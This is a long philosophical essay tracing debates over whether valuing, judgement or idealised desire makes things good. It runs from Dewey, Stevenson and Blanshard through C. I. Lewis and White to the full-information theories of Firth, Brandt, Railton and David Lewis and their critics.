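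The account also leaves out a distinction that Dewey drew in his reply to Prall. The dinner guest may come to like Anna less because he learns that someone else stood up for his brother, or that his friends laugh at her. Either fact might change his attitude, but only the first concerns what he liked her for. Stevenson can say that we disapprove of people who drop their friends for the second kind of reason, but Dewey can say that the first fact removes something the guest's liking contained, which explains why it matters in a way that the laughter doesn't.

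Stevenson's idea of a "persuasive definition" can be just as awkward for Dewey. Stevenson coined the term for an attempt to redirect people's attitudes by changing what a word describes while keeping its emotional force. For example, one man says that an acquaintance has no culture, because he has had little schooling and his grammar is bad. Another replies that culture in the true sense means imaginative sensitivity, which the acquaintance has in abundance. Dewey does something similar when he reserves "value" for enjoyments that have been through an inquiry. This need not embarrass him, since he could defend his usage by the consequences of adopting it, but it is then a recommendation rather than a discovery about what value consists in.

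### A whale that nobody saw

Emotivism may seem to imply a crude version of the constitution claim, on which suffering becomes bad when somebody disapproves of it. Blanshard attacks it on this ground. In his example, a ship strikes a whale, which dies after a long struggle to get free. A passenger finds the body five hours later and remarks that such suffering was a great evil. Blanshard argues that if "evil" only expresses the passenger's feeling, there was nothing bad in the suffering while it was going on. He then supposes that the second mate made the whole story up. The passenger's feeling is just as real, so on the emotivist view all the badness should still be there, although there was no whale.

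Blanshard's conclusions are absurd, as he intended, but Stevenson does not have to accept them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why in discussing Blanshard's similar example of a rabbit in a trap. Stevenson has a theory of what people are doing when they call something bad, but not of what makes it bad, which he regards as an ethical question about what to disapprove of. An emotivist can therefore sincerely say that the whale's suffering was bad at two in the morning and would have been bad even if nobody had learned of it. In saying so he expresses his horror at suffering, including suffering that nobody sees, but after the mate confesses, the passenger has nothing left to be horrified at.

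A careful emotivist need not think that attitudes make things valuable. He treats the Euthyphro question as asking whether he objects to pain only on condition that somebody objects to it, and hardly anyone's objection to pain depends on that. Blanshard would still be dissatisfied, because he wants the badness to be a feature of the suffering. The emotivist agrees that suffering is bad even if nobody objects to it, but he does not accept Blanshard's account of what that means.

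### Lewis on what we feel and what we predict

C. I. Lewis thought emotivists had overlooked how much of valuing is ordinary prediction. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), he distinguished the value a person feels directly from judgements about what will produce it.

A man lies down on a mattress in a shop and feels comfortable. Lewis does not count this as a judgement, because the man can't be mistaken about how it feels to him at the time. If he thinks he would be comfortable sleeping on it tonight, he is making a judgement, and one night will settle it. If he concludes that it is a comfortable mattress, he commits himself to any number of such predictions, about other nights and other sleepers. Comfortable nights make this conclusion more probable but never prove it.

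Lewis can therefore answer Ayer. People find value in experience whenever they enjoy something, and their judgements about what will produce it are as open to testing as judgements about which plants will survive the winter. The refinement claim is true of these judgements but doesn't apply to the felt value, which was never in error. The listener's pleasure at sixteen and her irritation at twenty were both what they seemed. But when she says the song was never any good, she makes a claim about what it can give to people who hear it, and her own pleasure at sixteen is evidence against that claim.

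Lewis explains what a value judgement predicts more clearly than Dewey ever does, but his account also puts the feelings themselves beyond criticism. Brentano would have said that a man who enjoys watching a dog in pain is making a mistake in feeling. Lewis has to say that the man finds real, immediate value in the experience, and can object only to what else it involves, such as the dog's pain and the sort of person the man becomes.

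### White's objection

Lewis did not think predictions about enjoyment settle what is right. Morton White, a younger American philosopher, argued in 1949 that Dewey had failed to see the problem and that Lewis had seen it but could not solve it. White's argument against Dewey starts from the difference between the desired and the desirable, which Dewey treated much like the difference between the satisfying and the satisfactory.

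1. To call something desirable is to say that people ought to desire it.
2. According to Dewey, empirical inquiry can establish this, because the desirable is what people desire under suitable conditions, for instance when they know its causes and effects.
3. Colours follow the same pattern. A scarf may look red tonight because of the lamp, but it really is red only if it looks red to normal observers in normal light.
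4. "It looks red under normal conditions" is still a statement about how the scarf looks. It doesn't say that anyone is under an obligation.
5. In the same way, "people desire it under suitable conditions" is still a statement about what people desire.
6. If adding conditions were enough to turn a fact about desire into an "ought", adding them to a fact about looking should do the same, and it doesn't.
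7. So Dewey's definition leaves out the "ought" in step 1.

Dewey's defenders could reply that suitable conditions for desiring differ in kind from normal light. But they have to say what makes the conditions suitable. If they mean only that the conditions are usual, or that the person has a lot of information, step 5 stands. If they mean conditions under which people's desires deserve to guide them, they have put an "ought" into the definition, and we need to know how inquiry establishes that "ought". Philosophers who later defined value by what people want under suitable conditions faced the same choice.

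Sidney Hook, a former student of Dewey's, replied to White in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sidney Hook*, he thought that a naturalistic ethics could give moral decisions an objective basis, and he opposed emotivism as a form of relativism or nihilism. He argued that a judgement of desirability gets its force from the problem it is meant to solve, and that White had considered the judgement apart from any such problem and then complained that it had no force.

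For example, an electrician has to disconnect the red wire, but every wire in the cellar looks brown. She shines a torch on them and finds that the left-hand one is red. This is an ordinary fact about colour, and she learns from it what she should do. Hook is therefore right that a factual statement can guide action without any special moral ingredient. But it guides her only because she already has to disconnect the red wire. The same fact would guide a burglar disabling an alarm equally well, and we would not say that the burglar ought to cut the wire.

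Dewey could answer that we can also examine the burglar's aim, as a separate problem, while holding other aims fixed. This is reasonable, since nobody evaluates everything at once. But this means that every "ought" reached by inquiry rests on others that the inquiry took for granted. Hook has therefore shown how facts and aims work together, but not how to define an obligation by facts about desire.

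Sinclair (2014), in *Dewey and White on Value, Obligation, and Practical Judgment*, thinks that readers have misunderstood both men. He takes White's complaint to be that Dewey had no empirical definition of moral judgements that kept their character as obligations, not that Dewey was trying to derive an "ought" from an "is". Sinclair replies that Dewey was not trying to define obligations. On this reading, Dewey's practical judgements are fallible directives for dealing with problems that disrupt what people are doing. "He had better see a doctor", for example, is advice that may turn out to be bad. Sinclair also argues that Dewey's account of inquiry gives no support to White's assumption that describing and prescribing are logically separate.

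This is a better defence than Hook's, because it explains why Dewey never offered the definition that White wanted. It also fits the examples Dewey used from 1915 onwards, most of which are about what someone would do well to choose. It helps less where people are obliged to do something whether or not it solves a problem for them. A man who borrowed money from a friend, now dead, owes it to her children even if they don't know about the loan and he never thinks about it. His life is running smoothly, so he has no problem that requires a directive. In the 1932 *Ethics* Dewey traced such duties to the claims that people living together make on one another. That may be correct, but it is a separate account of obligation that doesn't use the definition of the desirable.

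Dewey wrote his own answer to White, but it was published only after Dewey's death. White replied to it in *Desire and Desirability* (1996), nearly half a century after the original exchange.

### A principle freely adopted

Lewis accepted the gap between the good and the right, writing that valuation is always empirical but that facts alone can never determine what is right and just. White thought this left Lewis with a dilemma, because Lewis recognised only two kinds of knowledge, of empirical truths and of analytic truths, which hold because of what their terms mean. If statements about what is right are not empirical, then either they are all analytic or nobody can know them.

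Sánchez García (2017), in *A review of Morton White's criticisms concerning Clarence Irving Lewis' theory*, replies that White overlooked the word "alone". Lewis thought that judgements of what is right need both facts and a principle that the facts don't supply. He held that we contribute such principles ourselves, adopting them freely to organise experience, and may replace them if they serve us badly, as we might change how we classify plants. Lewis answered White in a lecture at Swarthmore College in 1949, but it was not published until 1969, and in the meantime White repeated the criticism.

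The reply avoids White's objection, but a principle that people adopt freely looks rather like one of Stevenson's attitudes. If one person adopts a principle of fairness and another puts his own family first, both can apply their principles to the same facts without error. Lewis can say that one principle works better in practice, but he then has to specify the purpose it serves better.

### Judging Henry VIII

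Blanshard's complaint, unlike White's, was that Dewey's theory of thinking had led Dewey to misdescribe what people do when they make value judgements.

Blanshard had been reading the historian J. A. Froude on Henry VIII's divorce from Catherine of Aragon. Many thoughtful people have called Henry's conduct monstrous, but Froude concluded that the circumstances justified it. Blanshard wonders who is right. He is not torn between two desires, as Dewey's deliberators are, and he has nothing to decide. Going to the library would bring him more evidence but would not itself answer the question. Yet Dewey says that when we blame someone our reference is "prospective, not retrospective". Blanshard replies that Henry was guilty only if he was guilty when he acted.

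Dewey's best answer is to separate what a verdict is about from why people reach it. People investigate a train crash to prevent the next one, but their finding that the signalman was careless is about the signalman. Similarly, we can ask whether Henry's decision was a good answer to the problem he faced. That depends on what he was trying to secure, what else he could have done and what he could have foreseen, and historians can look for evidence of all three.

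This saves most of Dewey's method, but he has to give up the claim that all judgements of value concern unfinished situations. He has to concede even more on whether judgement constitutes value. The buyer in the clothes shop may help to make the blue suit the better one for him by deciding what sort of person to be. But if Henry's divorce was wrong, our judging it so four centuries later is not part of what made it wrong.

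### A solitary animal in pain

In another of Blanshard's examples, a man named Jones finds that his dog has climbed on his bed with muddy feet and torn a hole in the cover. Jones is furious and beats the dog without mercy, wanting to hurt it. If things became good because somebody desired them, the dog's pain would be good. Blanshard also rejects the view that the pain is bad because most people dislike such things. He thinks that the misery of a dog, a crayfish or an earthworm, if such creatures can be miserable, would be evil even if the animal were the only sentient being in the universe and too simple to desire anything. Nobody in such a universe could judge the pain to be bad, so the example also counts against the view that badness depends on judgement.

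Dewey can easily answer the case of Jones. *The Desired and the Desirable in Dewey's Ethics* (1963) interprets Dewey as holding that a thing is desirable only if somebody desires it, but that being desired is not enough to make it desirable. Jones's desire would not survive calm reflection on its consequences. The solitary animal is a harder case for Dewey, because on this interpretation an end to its pain is desirable only if someone desires it, and Blanshard supposes that nobody does.

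Dewey gives a better answer in a passage that Welchman quotes in a later essay on his moral philosophy. There Dewey distinguishes valuation from the "direct, active, non-cognitive experience of goods and bads". On this account the animal undergoes something bad, even though it can't evaluate the experience and nobody else is there to do so. That is surely right, and by saying it Dewey concedes that some things are bad without anyone having judged them. He can reserve the word "valuation" for what thinkers do, but he can't then say that an unexamined pain is only a problem about value.

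Blanshard's earthworm example is a weaker objection to Perry than to Dewey. If the earthworm doesn't mind its pain and has no urge at all to escape it, we may doubt that it is miserable. If it does mind, it has an aversion, which Perry counts as an interest. So the example works well against the idea that value requires judgement, but leaves it possible that value requires liking or disliking.

### Acting against one's own judgement

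Dewey measures how much people value an end by what they do to get it. Blanshard objects that a man may take another drink or embezzle money while knowing that it is wrong. If his behaviour showed what he thinks good, he would have to think embezzling good, which he doesn't.

Dewey's own distinctions help him here. What the man does shows what he prizes, but he may appraise the same thing quite differently. Welchman notes that Dewey thought this extremely common, and quotes his remark that we "hoist the banner of the ideal" and then march wherever circumstances reward us. Dewey also held that habits can move people to act without any desire. In Welchman's example, a mother who always puts her daughter to bed at eight does so when she sees that it is eight o'clock, without needing a further wish. Similarly, a drinker may pour himself a whisky at six from habit, while judging that he shouldn't.

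The embezzler is a harder case. He has falsified the accounts every month for a year, which takes thought and care, so he isn't acting on habit or a passing craving. Dewey could say that the man has appraised the fraud as an effective way of paying his debts and, in light of everything else, as wrong, but that only the first appraisal has affected what he wants. This seems true to life, but it also shows that someone can complete an evaluation and reach the right conclusion without refining his attitude at all.

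Stevenson has a related difficulty, since he thought that recognising something as good makes a person more inclined to act in its favour. He can say that the embezzler has some inclination to stop but that his need for money outweighs it. But Welchman points out that sincere people sometimes reach a conclusion about what to do and feel no inclination to do it, which is harder for an emotivist to explain.

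### When a conflict ends

Blanshard also attacks Dewey's test for a course of action, which is whether it resolves the conflict that led to it. A man lying in bed is torn between laziness and duty. He can end the conflict by getting up, or by giving himself a holiday and going back to sleep. Either would bring him peace, so he can't use the test to decide which is right.

Two of Blanshard's examples come from biography. Søren Kierkegaard wanted to devote himself to his studies and also to marry Regina Olsen. He broke off the engagement but still loved her and never got over the conflict. If he had married her and taken a professorship, his desires would have been in better harmony, but he would probably not have written the books that came out of his torment. Adolf Hitler describes in *Mein Kampf* how a long inner struggle ended when he became an antisemite. Antisemitism unified his impulses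 extremely well. Blanshard knew that Dewey abhorred Hitler, but argues that Dewey's theory gave him no adequate basis for doing so.

Dewey had said in a reply to Bertrand Russell that a solution must satisfy the conditions of the problem rather than the person, after an inquiry that is as honest and impartial as possible. Hitler's conclusion fails that requirement badly, since he believed falsehoods about Jews and gave no weight to what his aims would do to them. This is enough to answer the example, but the answer depends mostly on honesty and impartiality, and much less on resolving a particular conflict. Kierkegaard remains a problem, because he might have reached the peaceful solution honestly, and arguably the world, and perhaps Kierkegaard, did better without it.

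### A lover without feelings

Blanshard found Dewey's behavioural account of liking the hardest part of his theory to understand. By 1939 Dewey was using "liking" to name a way of behaving that others can observe, and he said that private feelings, if they existed as well, made no difference to any verifiable claim about valuation. Blanshard answered with a thought experiment from William James. A young man sends flowers at the right moments and responds perfectly to everything his beloved says. Then she learns that he isn't conscious, so he has never seen her, heard her voice or liked her. His behaviour will go on exactly as before, but Blanshard expected her to run from him in horror.

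Most people would agree that she has lost what she cared about. Dewey's best defence is that we can find out what someone likes only from what they do and say. That is true of the evidence for a liking, but it doesn't settle what a liking is. His other writings don't need so strict a doctrine. In Eames's account of *Experience and Nature*, a person first feels a quality and only later learns to call it anger, fear or love, when other people teach her what it leads to. Behaviour is among the things that give the feeling its meaning.

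### Eames's two readings

Eames complained in 1961 that Dewey never made clear when enjoyment turns into appraisal. This lack of clarity also explains why critics attacked Dewey for such different doctrines. His texts permit two readings, and each leads to a familiar position he wanted to avoid.

If valuing and evaluation are separate, Dewey becomes a realist, because the judgement has to match a value that existed before it. If they differ only in emphasis, the conclusion depends on which passages a reader has in mind. Dewey often calls the enjoyment, the shock of trouble and even the process of inquiry immediate, so some readers will conclude that value is a matter of feeling throughout. But he also remarks that ends-in-view are made of ideas, so others will conclude that the real value is the one that thought constructs.

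Eames also sees a difficulty at the other end of the process. After an inquiry, a person may have a well-tested idea of what would be good, but she still has to get from that idea back to something she can enjoy. Dewey doesn't explain how in his writings on value.

Eames's own solution draws on the rest of Dewey's philosophy. Feelings are connected with their causes and consequences before anybody studies them, and the same creature both feels and thinks, so thought never has to cross from one realm into another. When someone discovers a connection between a cause and its effect, she can use it as a means to an end, and what she has learned can alter what she feels next time.

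This is a plausible account of how thinking changes what we like, and it is enough to support the claim that reflection can refine what we value. But it makes the claim that judgement constitutes value harder to defend, which Eames does not mention. Ice cream gave the woman stomach aches for weeks while she blamed the coffee, and her discovery changed what she wanted but not what had been making her ill.

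## What a fully informed person would want, 1952 to 2009

The woman with the stomach aches kept wanting ordinary ice cream because she didn't know that it was causing them. If she had known, she would have wanted the lactose-free kind. In the second half of the twentieth century, several philosophers tried to explain value in terms of what people would want if they knew more. On such a theory, the lactose-free kind was already better for her while she was blaming the coffee, even though nobody had yet judged that it was.

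The theories share a formula. X is good for a person if and only if that person, idealised in respect C, would want X, or would want her actual self to want it. Idealising a person means imagining her with certain improvements, such as more knowledge or a livelier imagination. Roderick Firth published an early version in 1952, and Richard Brandt published another in 1979. Peter Railton turned the idealised person into an adviser in *Moral Realism* (1986), and David Lewis published his own version in 1989.

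| Theory | Who responds | Condition C | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | Any ideal observer | Knows and vividly imagines all the non-moral facts, and has no stake in the matter | Approves or disapproves |
| Brandt | The person herself | Has gone over the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly | Still desires X |
| Railton | A better-informed version of the person | Knows everything about herself and her surroundings, and reasons faultlessly about means | Wants her actual self to want X |
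| Lewis | "We" | Imagine fully what X would be like | Desire to desire X |

The formula leaves the Euthyphro question open. The idealised person's wanting X might be what makes X good, or it might only be a very reliable sign that X is good, just as a working thermometer reads 39 if and only if the patient's temperature is 39 but doesn't cause that temperature.

### Firth's ideal observer

Firth was writing about right and wrong, so he replaced the particular person in the formula with an observer who could be anybody. On his analysis, calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of disapproval. Jason Kawall, who has also written on ideal observer theories, calls Firth's paper perhaps the best-known explicit defence of one.

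Firth chose the observer's traits by looking at how people already try to settle moral questions. Someone who says "You'd think differently if it were your own brother" is complaining of partiality, so the observer must be disinterested and dispassionate. He must also be consistent, know all the non-moral facts, and be "omnipercipient", or able to imagine all those facts as vividly as if he were perceiving them. He is otherwise a normal human being. Firth avoids circularity by restricting the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts, as noted on a reference page at EPFL, the Swiss technical university. If the observer had to know which acts were wrong, we couldn't use his reactions to explain what wrongness is.

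Hume's true critics were real people, whereas Firth's ideal observer does not exist. Firth's theory doesn't need one to exist, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. He holds that wrongness consists in how such an observer would react, so the idealised response makes the act wrong.

Firth's theory is absolutist, because the truth of a moral statement doesn't depend on who makes it. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that this lets Firth explain how people can really disagree about ethics, since they make conflicting claims about the same observer.

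This works only if all ideal observers would react alike, and Brandt doubted that they would. He had studied the ethics of the Hopi in Arizona, whose children sometimes caught small birds and played with them on strings until the birds died. Hopi adults saw little wrong in this. Brandt looked for a false belief that would explain their attitude, such as that birds feel no pain, but didn't find one. So a Hopi and a Bostonian might still disagree about the birds even if both became ideal observers. On Firth's account, the game is wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove of it, so it isn't wrong if even one would be indifferent.

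### Brandt and the desires that survive

By 1979, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Brandt was asking about each person's own desires. He calls a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, and nobody praises or blames her for what she wants. She needs only the facts available to her, roughly what the science of her day accepts and what the public evidence supports.

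Suppose a woman has avoided dogs since a terrier bit her when she was four. Whenever her neighbour's spaniel comes near, she pictures how rarely such dogs bite, how this one behaves with children, and how much she would enjoy walking with her neighbour. Doing this once has no effect, but after fifty times her aversion may be gone. In Brandt's sense, the aversion was irrational if this repetition removes it and rational if it persists.

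That last result is uncomfortable, because her aversion may respond to something real about dogs, or she may merely have acquired it so early that facts no longer affect it. Brandt knew that some early desires might resist the treatment, and he accepted that they would then count as rational. Allan Gibbard pointed out the opposite problem, that vivid facts can destroy harmless desires. A dinner guest who kept picturing what was happening in everyone else's digestive tract might lose all desire to eat with others, but this would hardly show that eating with others is worthless.

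Brandt thought the ordinary word "good" was too vague and offered "rationally desired" as a clearer replacement. Because he did not claim to report what people mean by "good", Moore's open question argument, which is about meaning, doesn't apply to his proposal. On that proposal, what makes a thing good is that the desire for it survives the therapy, so survival isn't evidence that the thing was already good. But Stevenson would have called this a persuasive definition, and the examples of the dog and the dinner party give some reason not to accept it.

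### Railton's traveller

Railton, who says he learned from Brandt's work, wanted a theory under which people can discover what is good for them much as they discover other facts. He begins with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. A thing is good for A if A+ would want A to want it.

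He asks what A+ wants for A because A+ may want different things for himself. A+ has no use for an encyclopedia, for example, since he already knows what is in it, but he may well want A to read one. So A+ has to consider what he would want to want if he were in A's position, with A's limitations.

Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels wretched while travelling abroad and craves a tall glass of milk, partly because it is familiar.

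1. Lonnie is homesick and also dehydrated. He can't tell that he is dehydrated by attending to how he feels.
2. Milk is hard to digest. It would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse.
3. Plenty of clear liquid would soon help his body, and this would help with his homesickness too.
4. Lonnie-Plus knows all this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear liquid, and what will happen if the dehydration continues.
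5. Taking everything into account, Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place.
6. Clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, although he wants milk.

Railton holds that facts about Lonnie and his situation, rather than Lonnie-Plus's wish, make the liquids good for Lonnie. These facts, which Railton calls the reduction basis, include Lonnie's dehydration, his tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, and the effects of the drinks he can get. Railton compares them with the physics of a uranium sample. Someone who knew all the relevant physics might put the chance of a certain rate of decay at one in five, but the chance is one in five because of the physics, not because of her estimate.

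On this account the idealised response is evidence. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, likewise takes Railton to hold that natural facts, independent of anyone's opinions, constitute what is good for a person. The comparison with uranium is not quite exact, because we can say what a rate of decay is without mentioning physicists. Railton needs Lonnie-Plus to explain why Lonnie's dehydration is among the facts that make a drink good for him, while the colour of his suitcase isn't. His explanation is that Lonnie-Plus would take the dehydration into account in forming his wish. The idealised wish therefore determines which facts make the drink good.

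Railton also intends interests to explain what happens to people. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants were closer to what was good for him. It makes no difference whether Tad knew about dehydration or was just lucky. Merely believing that one's wants match one's interests doesn't have this effect, since Lonnie could be quite confident that milk was good for him and still stay listless.

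Lonnie may eventually come to want what is good for him without understanding why. In the rest of the story, he drinks the milk and feels worse, then buys some 7-Up because he recognises the sign in a shop window. He feels better and has several more bottles, and the next time he falls ill abroad he looks for 7-Up. His wants have moved closer to his interests because acting on them had good or bad results. This resembles Dewey's account of how people learn what to value, except that Lonnie needn't form any judgement about it. The process depends on prompt and noticeable results, so he wouldn't learn from a drink that harmed him thirty years later.

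### Lewis on desiring to desire

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his 1989 paper, defines values as the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He then has to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

*What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) sets out the answers. To value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who desires a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. The ideal conditions are full imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. Someone who wonders whether solitude is a value should imagine weeks of it in detail, including the silence, long evenings and the relief of not having to talk, and see whether she then wants to want it. "We" may include everyone if everyone has the same dispositions, but in the extreme case a speaker can speak only for herself.

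Lewis says his theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, so the idealised response makes things valuable. People can still be wrong about what is valuable, because they may not have imagined it properly. He is more troubled that if we had different dispositions, different things would be values. He denies that his theory quite implies this, but adds that it "comes too close for comfort". One way to avoid the implication is to define values by the dispositions we *actually* have. Then, if people had grown up delighting in cruelty, cruelty would still not have been a value. But those people could likewise define values by their own dispositions and conclude that kindness is not a value.

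In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, from the same symposium, Smith (1989) finds this device unsatisfying. A citizen of Leningrad who loves his city doesn't think that a Berliner who prefers Berlin has made a mistake, and it would be absurd of him to disapprove. But when we disapprove of a man who cares only for himself, we think there is something wrong with him. If justice is worth caring about only because it is in our nature to care about it, our disapproval looks like a dislike of people who grin all the time. It would be a fact about us, and he would have no reason to take it seriously.

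Smith therefore fills in condition C differently. On his account, an act is right for someone if she would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One such principle might be that if a person is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is to that extent desirable. If the principle is valid, everyone who reasons properly will have the desire, and a selfish man is making a mistake. Smith admits that there may be no valid principles of this kind, in which case all claims of rightness would be strictly false unless we revised the concept. Lewis suspected that calling such a disposition "rational" was only a verbal trick. The principle also already includes the claim that relieving pain is desirable, so on Smith's version it explains why the act is right, and the idealised desire looks more like a result of the act's rightness than its source.

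If no such principles exist, we may not all respond alike, as Brandt thought in the case of the birds. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. Lewis can say that "we" then refers to a smaller group, but the more often he has to say this, the more disputes about value resemble the one between Leningrad and Berlin.

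Another objection, from Svavarsdóttir's *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (2020), is that people don't ignore the possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value. Lewis said that we do ignore it when we investigate values, and that his theory explains why, since it implies there is no such possibility. But someone may care a great deal about having her surroundings spotless and still doubt that spotlessness has much value. Lewis had asked for a detailed story of how the two could differ, and Svavarsdóttir thinks theology offers one. A believer might suppose that God has made humility valuable and that human beings are too proud ever to want to want it. This may be false, but it doesn't sound like a misuse of the word "valuable". Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not captured our ordinary concept of value, though we might do well to adopt his.

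### The same facts, differently presented

J. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that one can't give a person the facts without presenting them in some particular way, and that different presentations of the same facts can leave her with different desires. Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a house beside a railway. The agent could tell her that 47 trains pass each day, play her a recording of one, or show her a chart of the day on which the trains are thin grey lines with long white gaps between them. All three are accurate, but she wants the house after seeing the chart and not after hearing the recording. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't help, because the recording conveys the noise more vividly and the chart conveys the quiet more vividly.

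She could study all three, but her verdict may depend on which she saw last. Railton saw a similar difficulty. He hoped to work out what A+ would want by changing A's beliefs a few at a time, since we often know how a small change in belief would affect a desire. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would stop wanting to act on his craving. Railton acknowledged that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter, which he called a big "if".

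A defender could also accept that when accurate presentations lead to different desires, there is no fact about which option is better for her. Railton allows that A+ may find several sets of wants equally appealing. This is quite believable for close decisions, but it would be more worrying if most important decisions were like this.

Lewis would answer differently. He asks for full imaginative acquaintance, so the best presentation is the one closest to living in the house, probably a very long recording with the silences left in. But people also value things they will never experience, such as their grandchildren doing well after they themselves die. It is hard to say what imagining this from the inside would involve, or why a vivid picture of it should count for more than a plain description.

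### One judge for many lives

David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that one person could know all her possible lives well enough to compare them, even if they were presented to her perfectly. Sobel raised this doubt in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Rosati in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995).

Reading about a life doesn't tell a person what it would be like to live it, so full information seems to require something like first-hand experience. But some lives are the way they are partly because the people living them haven't experienced the alternatives. Sobel's example is an Amish life. Someone who remembers twenty years as a jazz singer in Chicago can move to an Amish farm, but she won't find out what the life is like for a woman who has never known anything else. The listener and her pop song raise the same problem. To be fully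 informed about the song, she would have to know how the key change sounds both to someone who doesn't expect it and to someone who has heard it in a hundred other songs, but she can't hear it both ways at once.

Perhaps she could live each life in turn, forget it before the next begins, and recover all her memories at the end. None of the lives would then interfere with the others. But she would still have to compare them using the one temperament she has at the end. If she is bold, she will remember the quiet lives as dull, although they didn't seem dull to the timid person who lived them. Rosati argues that different lives take different personalities to appreciate. If the judge changes her personality to suit each life, we need to know which personality delivers the verdict. She may also have changed so much that the original woman has no reason to accept her as a judge of what is good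 for *her*.

Sobel adds that the idealised person, who knows what it is like to be fully informed, may regard her actual self's life much as we would regard our own lives after severe brain damage, and think her actual self better off dead. Railton can reply that she must consider what she would want if she were in her actual self's place. But she would still be judging from her own superior position, and Railton admits that she may be psychologically unable to set her present desires aside.

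These objections are strongest against the demand for *full* information. A couple who have lived in both Leeds and a Welsh village can compare the two fairly well without experiencing every possible life. A more modest theory could define what is better for them as what they would want after trying the options they actually face. But it would have to explain how much experience is enough, and it would lose the guarantee that no further fact could change the verdict, which was much of the reason for appealing to full information.

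Railton suggests a way to avoid having to imagine the judge, A+. He observes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, and that people whose desires differ a lot tend to differ in their beliefs too. If psychologists ever had a general theory of this connection, they could use facts about A to work out what A would want with full information. This fits his view that the underlying facts determine what is good for A. But the theory would have to predict a response that, if Sobel and Rosati are right, no one could have.

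### Whether the verdict moves anyone

One attraction of these theories was that they seemed to explain why learning that something is good for you should make you want it. Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), questioned the connection they draw between full information and motivation. There are two reasons to doubt it. The information may change what the idealised person wants in ways that have nothing to do with what is good, as with the unhappy dinner guest, and the actual person may not care what her idealised self wants.

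Suppose an accountant who has never thought about the oboe learns from an infallible machine that, if she were fully informed, she would want herself to take it up. She may be curious, but it would not be strange if she felt no inclination to buy one. White had complained that Dewey added conditions to a fact about desire and got only another fact about desire, and what the accountant learns seems to be a fact of that kind.

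Railton describes someone who wants a thing but suspects that she knows too little about it. If she learns that with full information she would still want herself to want it, her worry will fade. If she learns that she wouldn't, it will grow, though perhaps not enough to remove the desire. Railton doesn't claim that reason compels her to respond this way. He grants that her response may be "merely psychological", but he thinks a naturalistic theory of value should be built on such facts.

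This seems right about people who have doubts, but the accountant has none. She will probably ask the machine *why* she would want to play the oboe. If it tells her that she would love playing in a small group and that the local one needs an oboist, she may well become interested. The group would then be her motive, and the news about her idealised self would only have prompted her to ask. This fits Railton's view, on which the facts about her and the group make the oboe good for her. Lewis's view has less to offer her because, as Nolan observes, it links value to motivation indirectly, through what she would desire to desire in conditions she is not in.

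### Why idealise?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why we should appeal to idealised conditions at all. To find out the time, we look at an accurate watch in good light, because there is a fact about what time it is and these conditions help us to get it right. Someone who believes that values exist independently of our attitudes can explain the idealised conditions in the same way, by saying that informed, calm people are better at detecting what is valuable.

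A philosopher who says that attitudes *make* things valuable can't give this explanation, because on his view there is nothing for idealised attitudes to detect. He could say that his theory needs idealisation to avoid wrong answers, such as that milk was good for Lonnie. Enoch replies that this is a reason to want idealisation but doesn't explain why it belongs in the theory. If attitudes can create value, it is puzzling that only hypothetical attitudes, and not the ones people really have, should do so.

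The question is hardest for Firth and Lewis to answer, and for Brandt if we read his replacement for "good" as an account of what makes things worth wanting. Railton can partly avoid it, since Lonnie-Plus detects the facts that make clear liquids good for Lonnie. But those facts count as Lonnie's good only because of how Lonnie-Plus would respond to them, so Enoch can ask why Lonnie-Plus's response matters rather than Lonnie's.

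Sobel defended idealisation in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), although he had attacked full-information accounts fifteen years earlier. He argued that grounding value in attitudes is itself a reason to require that they be informed. The relevant attitude is the one a person has to the option itself, and if she has false beliefs about the option, her attitude may be to something else. Lonnie, for example, wants a drink that will settle his stomach. The glass of milk in front of him won't do that, so we learn little from his craving about his attitude to the milk. Giving him the facts lets him form an attitude to the milk itself, rather than overruling his attitude with a better one.

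This is a good answer, and it agrees with Dewey's reply to Prall that a liking is directed at an object as the person takes it to be. It also explains why she should imagine the object vividly, because someone who has only read the word "solitude" may have no real attitude to solitude yet. But it justifies less idealisation than most of these theories use. It gives no reason to make Firth's observer dispassionate, since an angry man can be angry at exactly what happened. It doesn't support Brandt's fifty rehearsals either, if the woman already knows that the spaniel is harmless and still dislikes it. And an informed person may take sadistic pleasure in exactly what he thinks he is enjoying, so anyone who relies on Sobel's reason for idealising has to accept what that person wants or find a different reason to exclude it.

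### Dewey without an ideal judge

Railton accepts it. He says some people may be so constituted that they need unappetising things to flourish, and that we should object to cruel desires by calling them morally bad, without pretending that satisfying them could never be good for anybody. Dewey would not have separated what is morally bad from what is good for a person so sharply.

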